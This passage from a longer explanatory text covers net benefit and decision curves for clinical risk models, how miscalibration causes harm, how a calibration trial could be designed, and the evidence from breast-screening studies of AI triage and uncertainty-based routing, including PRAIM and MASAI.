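The threshold t is the probability at which the two sides are equal, so t/(1 − t) = L/P. At a threshold of 10%, this ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one-ninth, as in the ovarian surgery example. (The cost rule for deferral runs the other way, from known costs to a threshold.)

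Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, used this ratio to define the net benefit of a model:

net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t).

Here n is the number of patients, TP is the number of ill patients at or above the threshold, and FP is the number of healthy patients at or above it. The calculation needs only the data used to test the model.

Suppose a calibrated model puts 80 of the 100 ill patients and 200 of the 900 healthy ones above 10%. A second model is identical except that it multiplies every patient's odds of disease by 4. It ranks the patients in the same order, so its AUROC for disease is the same. But a score of 10% now corresponds to a true risk of only 2.7%, and many more patients are above the threshold:

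| Strategy | Ill patients treated | Healthy patients treated | Accuracy | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated model | 80 | 200 | 78% | 0.058 |
| Model with inflated risks | 90 | 450 | 54% | 0.040 |
| Treat everyone | 100 | 900 | 10% | 0 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 |

Using the inflated risks means treating 260 more patients. Only 10 of these extra patients (3.8%) are ill, well below the 10% at which treatment is worthwhile.

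A net benefit of 0.058 is equivalent to treating 58 ill patients per 1,000 and no healthy ones. Recalibrating the second model would add 0.018, equivalent to treating 18 more ill patients or, at nine to one, giving 160 fewer needless treatments. *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) similarly interprets a net benefit of about 0.020 as 20 more patients per 1,000 correctly identified. These figures are equivalents, not patient counts. The calibrated model in the table finds 80 ill patients and wrongly flags 200 healthy ones.

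Oversampling rare cases during training can inflate predicted risks in this way. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026) presents a model that predicts which patients with Kawasaki disease will develop large aneurysms in the arteries of the heart. After oversampling, the model predicted about 18 times as many cases as occurred. The developers corrected this by shifting every patient's log-odds by the same constant, which leaves the ranking of patients by risk unchanged. The predicted total then matched the observed total, but the 95% interval for their ratio ran from 0.5 to 2.

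### Reading a decision curve

Doctors and patients disagree about the right threshold, so Vickers and Elkin plotted net benefit against a range of thresholds. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes the vertical axis as benefit and the horizontal axis as preference. A doctor who worries most about missing disease looks towards the left, and one who worries most about needless treatment looks towards the right. The plot also has lines for treating everyone and no one.

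To calculate such a curve for the 1,000 patients, suppose their true risks are as follows:

| True risk | Patients | Ill |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.7% | 50 | 0 |
| 0.7–2.7% | 410 | 10 |
| 2.7–10% | 260 | 10 |
| 10–31% | 180 | 30 |
| 31–64% | 80 | 35 |
| Above 64% | 20 | 15 |

The odds of disease rise by a factor of 4 from each boundary to the next. A model that multiplies the odds by 4 therefore flags one band too many at each of these thresholds, and a model that divides them by 4 flags one band too few. Three points on each curve are enough to show the pattern:

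| Threshold | Calibrated | Risks too high | Risks too low | Treat everyone | Treat no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | 0.078 | 0.076 | 0.074 | 0.075 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.058 | 0.040 | 0.044 | 0 | 0 |
| 31% | 0.028 | −0.009 | 0.013 | −0.300 | 0 |

The hospital should first decide which thresholds are reasonable for the treatment, and then look for the strategy with the highest net benefit in that range. It should be careful when comparing net benefit at different thresholds. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) notes that net benefit always gives a correctly identified ill patient a weight of 1, while the weight on healthy patients changes with the threshold. For the ovarian model ADNEX, clinicians' thresholds ran from 5% to 40%. A needless advanced surgery would count one-nineteenth as much as a correctly treated cancer at the 5% threshold, and two-thirds as much at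 40%.

### When a miscalibrated model is worse than none

In two cases in the table, using the model is worse than having no model. At a threshold of 31%, the model that overestimates risk does worse than treating no one. At 2.7%, the model that underestimates risk does slightly worse than treating everyone.

In *Calibration of risk prediction models*, Van Calster and Vickers (2015) ran simulations of 500,000 patients each, varying how common the disease was, how well the model discriminated, and how its predicted risks were miscalibrated. Miscalibration always reduced net benefit. Overestimated risks could make a model worse than treating no one at thresholds above the disease's frequency, and underestimated risks could make it worse than treating everyone at thresholds below it. Risks that were too extreme could do both. Risks that were too close to the average never made the model worse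 than either treating everyone or treating no one. Models were less likely to do worse than these defaults when they discriminated well or when the threshold was near the disease's frequency.

Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, gives an exact explanation. If s is the share of patients a model flags and r is the share of those who are ill, then

net benefit = s(r − t)/(1 − t).

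A model therefore beats treating no one only if r is above the threshold, and it beats treating everyone only if the share of ill patients among those it does not flag is below the threshold. At a threshold of 31%, the model with inflated risks flags 280 patients, of whom 28.6% are ill, so it does worse than treating no one. At a threshold of 2.7%, the model with low risks leaves 720 patients unflagged, of whom 2.8% are ill, so it does slightly worse than treating everyone. A hospital can make both checks with simple counts.

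Van Calster and Vickers also found that a real model could do harm. After chemotherapy for testicular cancer that has spread, surgeons often remove lymph nodes, which does not help if the nodes contain only benign tissue. The researchers fitted a model to 150 Norwegian patients to predict benign tissue and tested it on 315 patients in Indiana. Its AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.77, and its probabilities were too extreme. Using it was worse than assuming every patient had benign tissue at thresholds up to 15%, and worse than assuming none did at thresholds between 65% and 90%. The upper range probably matters more, because a surgeon would want to be fairly sure the tissue was benign before leaving the nodes in place. Recalibration removed the harm, though the researchers fitted and tested the correction on the same patients.

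They also cite a version of the Framingham heart-risk score that overestimated risk in British patients and was harmful at thresholds of about 20% and above. Of two prostate-cancer models, the Sunnybrook model underestimated risk at low thresholds and the PCPT model overestimated it at high ones. Sunnybrook had the better AUROC, at 0.67 against 0.61, according to Vickers and colleagues (2023) in *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit*. A doctor could not choose between the models on that basis, because each was harmful at some thresholds.

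### Objections to net benefit

Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, argue that miscalibration is harmful if correcting it would substantially improve net benefit, even if the model beats both simple defaults. For example, the inflated model beats both defaults at a 10% threshold, but using it without recalibration wastes the equivalent of 160 treatments per 1,000 patients.

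Rousson and Zumbrunn object that net benefit counts only the patients who get treatment, and propose an overall measure that also gives credit for leaving healthy people alone. For the untreated patients, the formula is

TN/n − FN/n × (1 − t)/t,

where TN and FN are the numbers of healthy and ill patients below the threshold. In the first example this gives 0.52 for the calibrated model and 0.36 for the inflated one. The numbers look more impressive, but at any one threshold they always put the strategies in the same order as net benefit does. The two formulas differ only by a multiplier and a constant that depend on the threshold and the disease's frequency.

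The threshold is harder to defend. Hoessly warns that net benefit is arbitrary unless the threshold reflects the real harms and benefits of the particular treatment. Plotting net benefit over a range of thresholds shows how disagreement about the threshold affects the result, but if two models' curves cross within that range, the hospital still has to decide whose preferences to follow.

Estimates of net benefit also vary by chance. With 1,000 patients, the estimate of 0.058 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.017. The difference of 0.018 between the calibrated and inflated models has a smaller margin, about 0.007, because both models score the same patients. Hoessly recommends showing this uncertainty as a band around the curve. Vickers and colleagues instead prefer the probability that using the model is beneficial and the value of collecting more information. Their approach suits the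 hospital, which has to choose a strategy even when the difference is not statistically significant.

If a model overestimates risk in one group of patients and underestimates it in another, the errors can cancel out in the net benefit, as they can in a calibration check. Suppose a model gives 200 women a 12% risk, but the true risk is 4% for half of them and 20% for the rest. At a 10% threshold, treating all 200 has a positive net benefit, but treating the low-risk half is worse than treating none of them. Hoessly gives a formal example of this problem. A hospital therefore needs to repeat the calculation for each group that might differ.

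### What the calculation assumes about doctors

All of these figures assume that doctors treat everyone above the threshold and no one below it. Real behaviour can be far from this. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight they should have.

Suppose doctors treat 60% of the patients the calibrated model flags, with no skill in choosing which, and none of the others. They would treat 48 ill patients and 120 healthy ones, for a net benefit of 0.035, which is lower than the 0.040 from following the inflated model every time. If they instead overruled the calibrated model using information it lacked, they could do better than the 0.058 from always following it.

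Treating everyone or no one may also be the wrong baseline. If the hospital's doctors already find 75 of the 100 ill patients and treat 150 healthy ones, their net benefit is 0.058, and replacing their judgement with the calibrated model's would not increase it.

Researchers must therefore measure reliance separately by recording each doctor's decision before and after she sees the score. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* (2026) recommends documenting how clinicians review, override or act on a model's advice from the start, instead of waiting until its accuracy is established.

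### A trial that would isolate calibration

A trial could test how calibration affects clinicians by giving them all the same cases and randomly assigning each clinician to see no score, the model's raw score or its recalibrated score. Comparing the two groups that see scores would show the effect of calibration, while comparing the recalibrated-score group with the no-score group would show whether the model helps at all.

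The correction must keep the cases in the same order, or the trial would also vary discrimination. Shifting the log-odds by a constant keeps the order, but isotonic regression may not. Developers should fit the correction to earlier patients and fix it before the trial begins. Both groups should see the same display, because a change of format could also affect decisions, as it may have in the skin-cancer study.

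Randomising clinicians is better than randomising patients. In the worked example, the raw score is 31% when the true risk is 10%, so a doctor who saw raw scores for some patients and recalibrated scores for others could not learn what 31% meant.

The trial could begin with past cases whose diagnoses are known. Every group could then judge the same patients, and nobody's care would depend on a misleading score. But with past cases, the trial could measure only what doctors would decide. A live trial would also have to record complications, delayed diagnoses and deaths, and follow untreated patients long enough to find missed disease. Showing doctors inflated risks would be defensible only if the hospital would otherwise use the raw score, and an independent committee should be able to stop the trial.

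The live trial would have to be large because recalibration changes few decisions that affect ill patients. In the worked example, the raw and recalibrated scores fall on opposite sides of the 10% threshold for 260 of every 1,000 patients, only 10 of whom are ill. Suppose the difference in scores changes the decision for a quarter of them. Recalibration would then prevent about 63 needless treatments per 1,000 patients but leave 2.5 more ill patients untreated. The numbers needed for an 80% chance of detecting each difference are very different:

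| Endpoint | Raw score | Recalibrated score | Patients needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients treated | 35% | 28.5% | 800 |
| Ill patients left untreated | 1.5% | 1.75% | 40,000 |
| Net benefit of the decisions | 0.056 | 0.060 | 66,000 |

Randomising clinicians instead of patients increases the required sample size further, because the same doctor tends to make similar decisions. If each doctor saw 100 patients, a correlation of 0.01 between outcomes for the same doctor's patients would roughly double the number of patients needed.

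The choice of endpoint could also reverse the result. Counting only missed disease would favour the inflated score, since doctors who treat more people miss fewer ill ones. Even if the endpoint were net benefit, the recalibrated score might not do better. In the experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues, exaggerated confidence helped people who had too rarely followed an adviser more accurate than they were.

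### What guidelines and regulators ask for

Hospitals can estimate net benefit from published studies only if developers report enough detail. *Clinical Prediction Models for Prognosis of Colorectal Liver Metastases* (2024) reviewed 71 studies of models for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. Thirty did not report calibration, and only 12 included a decision curve.

Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, set out what such studies should report. Their 27-item checklist asks researchers to

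- name every measure of performance they used, with calibration and clinical utility among the examples
- explain how they chose any threshold
- describe any recalibration and report the model's performance after it
- say whether they recalibrated after correcting for rare outcomes, as the Kawasaki researchers did
- give confidence intervals for performance, including in important groups of patients.

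The confidence intervals describe the model's average performance. No item covers how uncertain the probability is for an individual patient, although Barreñada and colleagues found that equally good models could give the same woman very different risk estimates.

DECIDE-AI covers the next stage, when clinicians first use a system on a small number of real patients. In *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) ask for evidence on clinical utility, safety and how people work with the system. According to *New reporting guidelines for healthcare AIs released*, they left out users' trust because there is no accepted way to measure it. CONSORT-AI, a guideline for full trials, calls for researchers to report how people interacted with the AI and to analyse its errors.

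These are reporting standards, so a study can follow them while describing a badly calibrated model. Collins and colleagues state that TRIPOD+AI does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a model and is not a tool for judging quality. Regulators decide separately whether a company may sell a product. Vasey and colleagues note that usability tests are already an integral part of that process for new medical devices. A member of the UK regulator's staff helped write both guidelines, but neither sets a maximum calibration error or a minimum net benefit.

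## Evidence from breast screening: from replayed records to a randomised trial

Breast screening is the best-tested setting for dividing cases between an AI and doctors, partly because of its size. In the Netherlands alone, 874,391 women had a screening mammogram in 2024, according to Gommers's thesis *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (2026). Studies need to be large because only about 1% of examinations lead to a cancer diagnosis, so a study of 10,000 women may include fewer than 100 cancers.

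In most European programmes, two radiologists independently read every mammogram. Researchers who replay past cases therefore have two human readings of each, and can work out what would have happened if an AI had done some of the readings instead. Programmes short of radiologists have a strong reason to take part in these studies, since most of the mammograms they read twice are normal.

Screening also provides a later check on missed cancers through interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening result and before the next round. The Dutch programme detects about 6,300 cancers a year, and doctors find another 2,200 within two years of a negative result. Not all of these are mistakes, because some tumours grow quickly or do not show on a mammogram. Estimates of the share visible in hindsight on the earlier images range from 17% to 58%.

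### Routing by risk and routing by uncertainty

A screening programme can use an AI's output in two ways to decide who reads a mammogram. Routing by risk gives more human attention to women who are more likely to have cancer. Routing by uncertainty, which is deferral in the sense used so far, gives more human attention to women for whom the AI is more likely to be wrong. The two rules can treat the same mammogram differently:

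| Mammogram | AI's probability of cancer | Routing by risk | Routing by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly normal | 0.1% | Less human reading | AI decides |
| Doubtful shadow | 30% | More human reading | Radiologists decide |
| Obvious tumour | 98% | More human reading | AI decides |
| Unusual image | 1%, but several networks disagree | Less human reading | Radiologists decide |

The system sends the unusual image to radiologists only if it measures uncertainty separately from the probability. If it treated every very low or very high probability as certain, it would let the AI decide that case too.

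Neither rule needs calibrated probabilities if the programme sets its thresholds using past examinations. But those thresholds can stop working when the population of women screened or the equipment changes. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated a Google system first on 115,973 past mammograms from England's National Health Service, and then on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites, where the system did not influence care. Scores on the live cases had shifted, and the researchers had to reset the threshold.

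### Referring unsure cases in past German records

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) simulated routing examinations by uncertainty. A network scored each examination from 0 to 1 for suspicion of cancer. It classified examinations below a lower threshold as normal and those above an upper threshold as suspicious. A radiologist decided the rest, so the rule resembles the one CoDoC applied to past mammograms.

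The researchers developed the network on examinations from six German screening sites and tested it at two others, on 2,793 examinations with cancer and 80,058 without. They weighted the results to reflect how rare cancer is in screening. The table shows the main setting and two alternatives:

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Examinations the AI correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
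| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| AI and radiologist, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Set to clear more women | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Set to find more cancers | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The AI was worse than the radiologist overall, but it improved her results when it decided only the cases with very high or very low scores. Its AUROC for cancer was 0.982 on those cases, compared with 0.951 on all cases. Moving the two thresholds that defined them changed the balance between missed cancers, false alarms and work saved.

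The sensitivities look high because the data contained only cancers that screening had detected. By definition, the two original readers and their consensus meeting had found 100% of them, so 89.8% is an improvement on one reader but not on double reading. Sensitivity is much lower in studies that also count later cancers. In the English records, with 39 months of follow-up, it was 43.7% for the first reader and 54.1% for the Google system. Some of those later cancers were probably not visible at screening, so the English and German percentages are not comparable.

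Leibig and colleagues also assumed that radiologists would accept all of the AI's confident answers, including wrong ones. They acknowledge that only a prospective study could show how radiologists would respond. Vara, the company developing the system, funded the work.

### A separate measure of uncertainty

Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center published a more direct test of uncertainty in *Radiology* in 2025. They replayed 41,469 examinations of 15,522 women from the Dutch programme, using half to choose thresholds and half to test them. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes the rule they tested. The AI produced a probability of malignancy and an estimate of its uncertainty. If the uncertainty was above a threshold, two radiologists read the examination as usual. Otherwise the AI alone decided whether to recall the woman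 for further tests.

Radiologists still had to read 61.9% of the examinations, and the results were close to those of standard double reading:

| Per 1,000 examinations | Double reading | AI when certain, radiologists otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| Women recalled | 23.9 | 23.6 |

Some press reports, including Allegretto's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, print these rates as percentages, which makes them ten times too high.

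The uncertainty estimate did identify the cases on which the AI was weaker. The AI's AUROC for cancer was 0.96 when it was certain and 0.87 when it was uncertain. Verboom told Allegretto that radiologists also made more mistakes on the uncertain examinations. Sending these examinations to people was still worthwhile. *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*, a detailed summary of the study, reports that the AI found fewer cancers on them than the radiologists did at the same specificity. On the certain examinations, the AI's sensitivity was 85.4% and the radiologists' was 88.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

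Verboom's team tried eight measures of uncertainty. The best was the entropy of the average probability for the most suspicious region of the mammogram. It was simple to compute and did at least as well as more elaborate measures. With two possible answers, entropy depends only on how far the probability is from 50%, so deferring by this measure seems closer to Leibig and colleagues' rule of deferring middle scores than the phrase "separate uncertainty measure" suggests. The three examples that RSNA shows fit this reading, with uncertainties of 0.57, 0.86 and 0.98 for examinations with malignancy scores of 30, 40 and 44 out of 100.

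The examination that scored 30 was the only one in which a confident AI would have missed a cancer that screening had found. The cancer was a ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which the abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts. One of the two original radiologists had also missed it.

### Is uncertainty a better guide than risk?

The Dutch study also tested routing by risk, in which radiologists read only the examinations with the highest scores. To match double reading, they had to read 91.1% of all examinations, compared with 61.9% under the uncertainty rule. The comparison may unfairly favour the uncertainty rule, which also let the AI recall women by itself. The AI could therefore offset a missed cancer by finding one that both radiologists had overlooked. Under the risk rule it could only clear women, so it could not make up for the cancers it missed. If the researchers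 required the risk rule to lose no cancers, a few with low scores could have forced radiologists to read nearly every examination.

Other replays found much larger savings from routing by risk when they accepted a small loss. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* covers 122,969 Norwegian examinations that an AI had scored from 1 to 10:

| Rule | Women recalled | Cancers detected at screening |
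|---|---|---|
| Double reading of all | 3.2% | 0.61% |
| AI clears scores 1–5 | 2.6% | 0.60% |
| AI clears scores 1–9 | 1.2% | 0.53% |

Clearing scores 1 to 5 halved the reading and missed about one in 60 detected cancers, while clearing scores 1 to 9 missed about one in eight. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026) reports a later Norwegian replay of 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms, in which risk-based triage reduced human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. These studies used different AI systems, so they do not establish which kind of routing is better. They suggest that the Dutch figure of 91.1% depends heavily on how many missed cancers the programme will accept.

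The Dutch replay used records from one screening unit with one manufacturer's equipment, and included only 34 interval cancers. Verboom told AJMC (2025) that the numbers would probably not apply in other countries. In the United States, for example, usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram. The 38.1% saving is in the number of examinations radiologists read. The saving in time may be smaller, because radiologists would keep the cases that are hard for the AI, which may take longer to read.

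The AI would also have made 19% of the recall decisions with no radiologist involved, although surveys find that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. Having radiologists check those recalls would add little work. They make up about 4.5 of the 23.6 recalls per 1,000 examinations, so the share of examinations that radiologists read would rise only from 61.9% to about 62.4%. But radiologists might overrule some correct recalls, which would lower the detection rate.

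### PRAIM: routine use in Germany

A replay cannot establish whether a woman had cancer if only the AI flagged her mammogram as suspicious, because nobody recalled her at the time. PRAIM, a study of routine screening at 12 German sites, avoided this problem by letting radiologists act on the AI's output. The study's report, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), covers 461,818 women and 119 radiologists.

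The AI was a later version of the system that Leibig and colleagues had tested. It tagged 56.7% of the examinations as normal and about 1.5% as highly suspicious, and left the rest untagged. If a radiologist judged one of the suspicious examinations normal, a feature called the safety net showed a warning, marked the area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Unlike in the simulation, radiologists still read every mammogram and made every decision.

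After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled about the same number of women either way.

These results depend on the adjustment because women were not randomly assigned to the two groups. A woman belonged to the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists had used the AI software for the final report. Radiologists could choose whether to use it for each examination, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the tagged examinations in the AI software and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for studying suspicious images. The AI group therefore had a higher share of examinations that looked normal (59.4%) than the comparison group (53.3%).

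Eisemann and colleagues discovered this habit during the study and changed their analysis plan. They gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given the tag and the radiologists. The adjustment made a large difference:

| Per 1,000 women | With AI, unadjusted | Without AI, unadjusted | With AI, adjusted | Without AI, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
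| Cancers detected | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

In the raw data, women in the AI group were more likely to be recalled, even though more of them had normal-looking mammograms. This is most likely because the radiologists who used the AI most also tended to recall more women. Adjusting for this is reasonable, but the claim that the AI caused no extra recalls depends on having adjusted for everything important. The main analysis adjusted for which radiologists read an examination and whether the AI had tagged it as normal, but not for how suspicious the untagged examinations looked, so it could miss a tendency to move the most suspicious of these to the other software. To check for bias, the researchers applied their method to an imaginary intervention that should have had no effect. They found a difference of 0.8%, but the interval ran from −9.9%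 to 11.6%, so the check cannot exclude a moderate bias.

The safety net gives more direct evidence because the study recorded what happened after each warning. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of the software's 2,233 warnings, and 204 of the women in those cases had cancer. The second radiologist might have caught some of these cancers without the warning. The study had not yet followed the women for long enough to show how many cancers radiologists missed by rejecting the other 1,156 warnings.

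The "normal" tag may have made radiologists less careful. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those without a tag or warning. In the AI group they found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations, or 0.13 per 1,000. In the other group they found 25 among 107,164, or 0.23 per 1,000. The difference is borderline statistically significant, and how radiologists chose their software may explain it.

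Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the tagged examinations. Radiologists would have had 56.7% less reading to do, and compared with screening without the AI, recalls would have been 15% lower and cancer detection 16.7% higher. The calculation subtracts the cancers that radiologists found among the tagged examinations, but it cannot account for cancers that both the radiologists and the AI missed.

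Detecting more cancers does not necessarily help women. About 60% of the extra cancers (one per 1,000 women) were DCIS, which does not always become dangerous, so some women may have been treated for a disease that would never have harmed them. If the AI finds dangerous cancers earlier, fewer should appear between screening rounds, but PRAIM had not yet measured this.

### MASAI: a randomised trial in Sweden

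The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) measured interval cancers in women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports results for 105,915 women assigned between April 2021 and December 2022. Neither the radiologists nor the women could choose the group, which removes the main weakness of PRAIM.

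In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas to help the radiologists. The main question was whether this would lead to more interval cancers, which the trial counted for up to two years after screening:

| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
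|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers over 2 cm or locally advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the AI group narrowly passed this test because the interval's upper end was an 18% increase. The trial did not show that the AI reduced interval cancers (p = 0.41). The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports an absolute difference of 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, and the data are compatible with anything from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

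Sensitivity was 6.7 percentage points higher in the AI group than in the other (p = 0.031). Sensitivity is the share of cancers found at screening, out of those plus the interval cancers, so it can rise because screening finds more cancers or because fewer appear later. The published rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, and the sensitivities then imply about 340 and 260 cancers found at screening. Most of the improvement therefore came from the roughly 80 extra cancers found at screening rather than the 11 fewer interval cancers.

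Because the women were randomly assigned, both groups should have had similar numbers of cancers at the start. Some of the extra cancers detected would probably otherwise have been found at the next screening or later, and others might never have caused harm. Detecting harmless cancers is less of a concern here than in PRAIM, because sensitivity rose for invasive cancer but not for in situ cancer. Following the women through later screening rounds would help show how much earlier the AI finds cancers.

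The saving in work comes mainly from reading most mammograms once instead of twice. If a tenth of examinations score 10 and are still read twice, then 1,000 examinations need 1,100 readings instead of 2,000, a reduction of 45%. The actual reduction was about 44%, according to earlier reports from the trial.

### What MASAI does not test

MASAI routed examinations by the AI's cancer risk score, not by the uncertainty of that score. A mammogram with a high enough score went to a second radiologist even if the uncertainty was low. Only one radiologist read a mammogram that scored 7, even if that score was highly uncertain. Because this routing depends only on the order of the scores, the trial is not evidence that calibrated confidence improves screening. Testing that would require a trial that varies only calibration.

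A radiologist also read every examination in MASAI. The trial supports replacing the second reader for most women, but it did not let the AI clear or recall anyone by itself, which the rules of Leibig's and Verboom's teams would allow. If the AI gives a visible cancer a low score, a single radiologist can still find it, but if no one reads the mammogram, the cancer will go undetected until it causes symptoms or shows up at the next screening round.

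The trial also cannot separate the effect of routing from the effect of the marks on suspicious areas. In reader studies for her thesis, Gommers found that AI support improved radiologists' accuracy when its output was correct and reduced it when the output was poor. With AI support, they also searched less of the breast and looked longer at the areas that contained tumours. The marks might therefore account for all of the extra cancers found in MASAI, and going from two readers to one might have caused a few to be missed. To find out, a trial would need four groups: single or double reading according to risk, with and without marks, and double reading for everyone, with and without marks.

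### New results and planned trials

At RSNA's conference in late 2026, Kim, Bahl and colleagues presented a reader study that varied whether radiologists received information about the AI's reliability. Hall (2026) describes their system in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*. It puts each mammogram in one of three zones. The AI's positive answers are reliable in the first zone, and its negative answers are reliable in the second. In the third, the AI is uncertain and the system suggests that radiologists rely on their own judgement.

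| Reading | Sensitivity | Share of negative results that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| With a standard AI score | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| With the three zones | 95.0% | 94.6% |

This is a much bigger effect than dermatologists showed when they saw an AI's certainty, but the test was very unlike screening. When 1% of women have cancer, more than 99% of negative results are correct even if the reader misses a third of the cancers. The share of correct negative results could be as low as 66.4% only if cancers were very common in the test set. If specificity was about 75%, for instance, roughly half of the cases must have been cancers.

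The study found no statistically significant differences in specificity or AUROC. A large rise in sensitivity without a clear rise in AUROC could mean that radiologists became more willing to recall women, and that the study was too small to detect the extra false alarms. Bahl called for larger studies in varied screening populations. The study compared types of display, and Hall reports no comparison of calibrated and uncalibrated scores.

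Gommers proposes combining the two kinds of routing. The AI alone would clear examinations with a low probability of cancer and high certainty, and one or two radiologists would read the rest, depending on how certain the AI was. Verboom's paper, as quoted in AJMC's *AI Assisted Mammography Practical Applications*, similarly concludes that an AI alone could interpret the low-probability, high-certainty examinations while radiologists read all the others. This would leave every recall to a person. Verboom's team is planning a prospective study.

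PROTECTED-AI, a randomised trial still under discussion in the Netherlands when Gommers wrote, would come closer to testing an AI that decides alone. In one group, the AI would pick out examinations it judged normal and in no need of human reading, and help radiologists with the rest. Radiologists would still read the normal ones outside the trial, and their readings would determine the women's care. The trial could therefore count cancers that radiologists found but the AI would have missed, without putting those women at risk.

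Such a trial would have to be very large. In PRAIM, radiologists found between 0.13 and 0.23 cancers per 1,000 examinations that the AI had tagged as normal. At those rates, 60,000 examinations tagged as normal would contain only about 8 to 14 cancers that a radiologist would have found.
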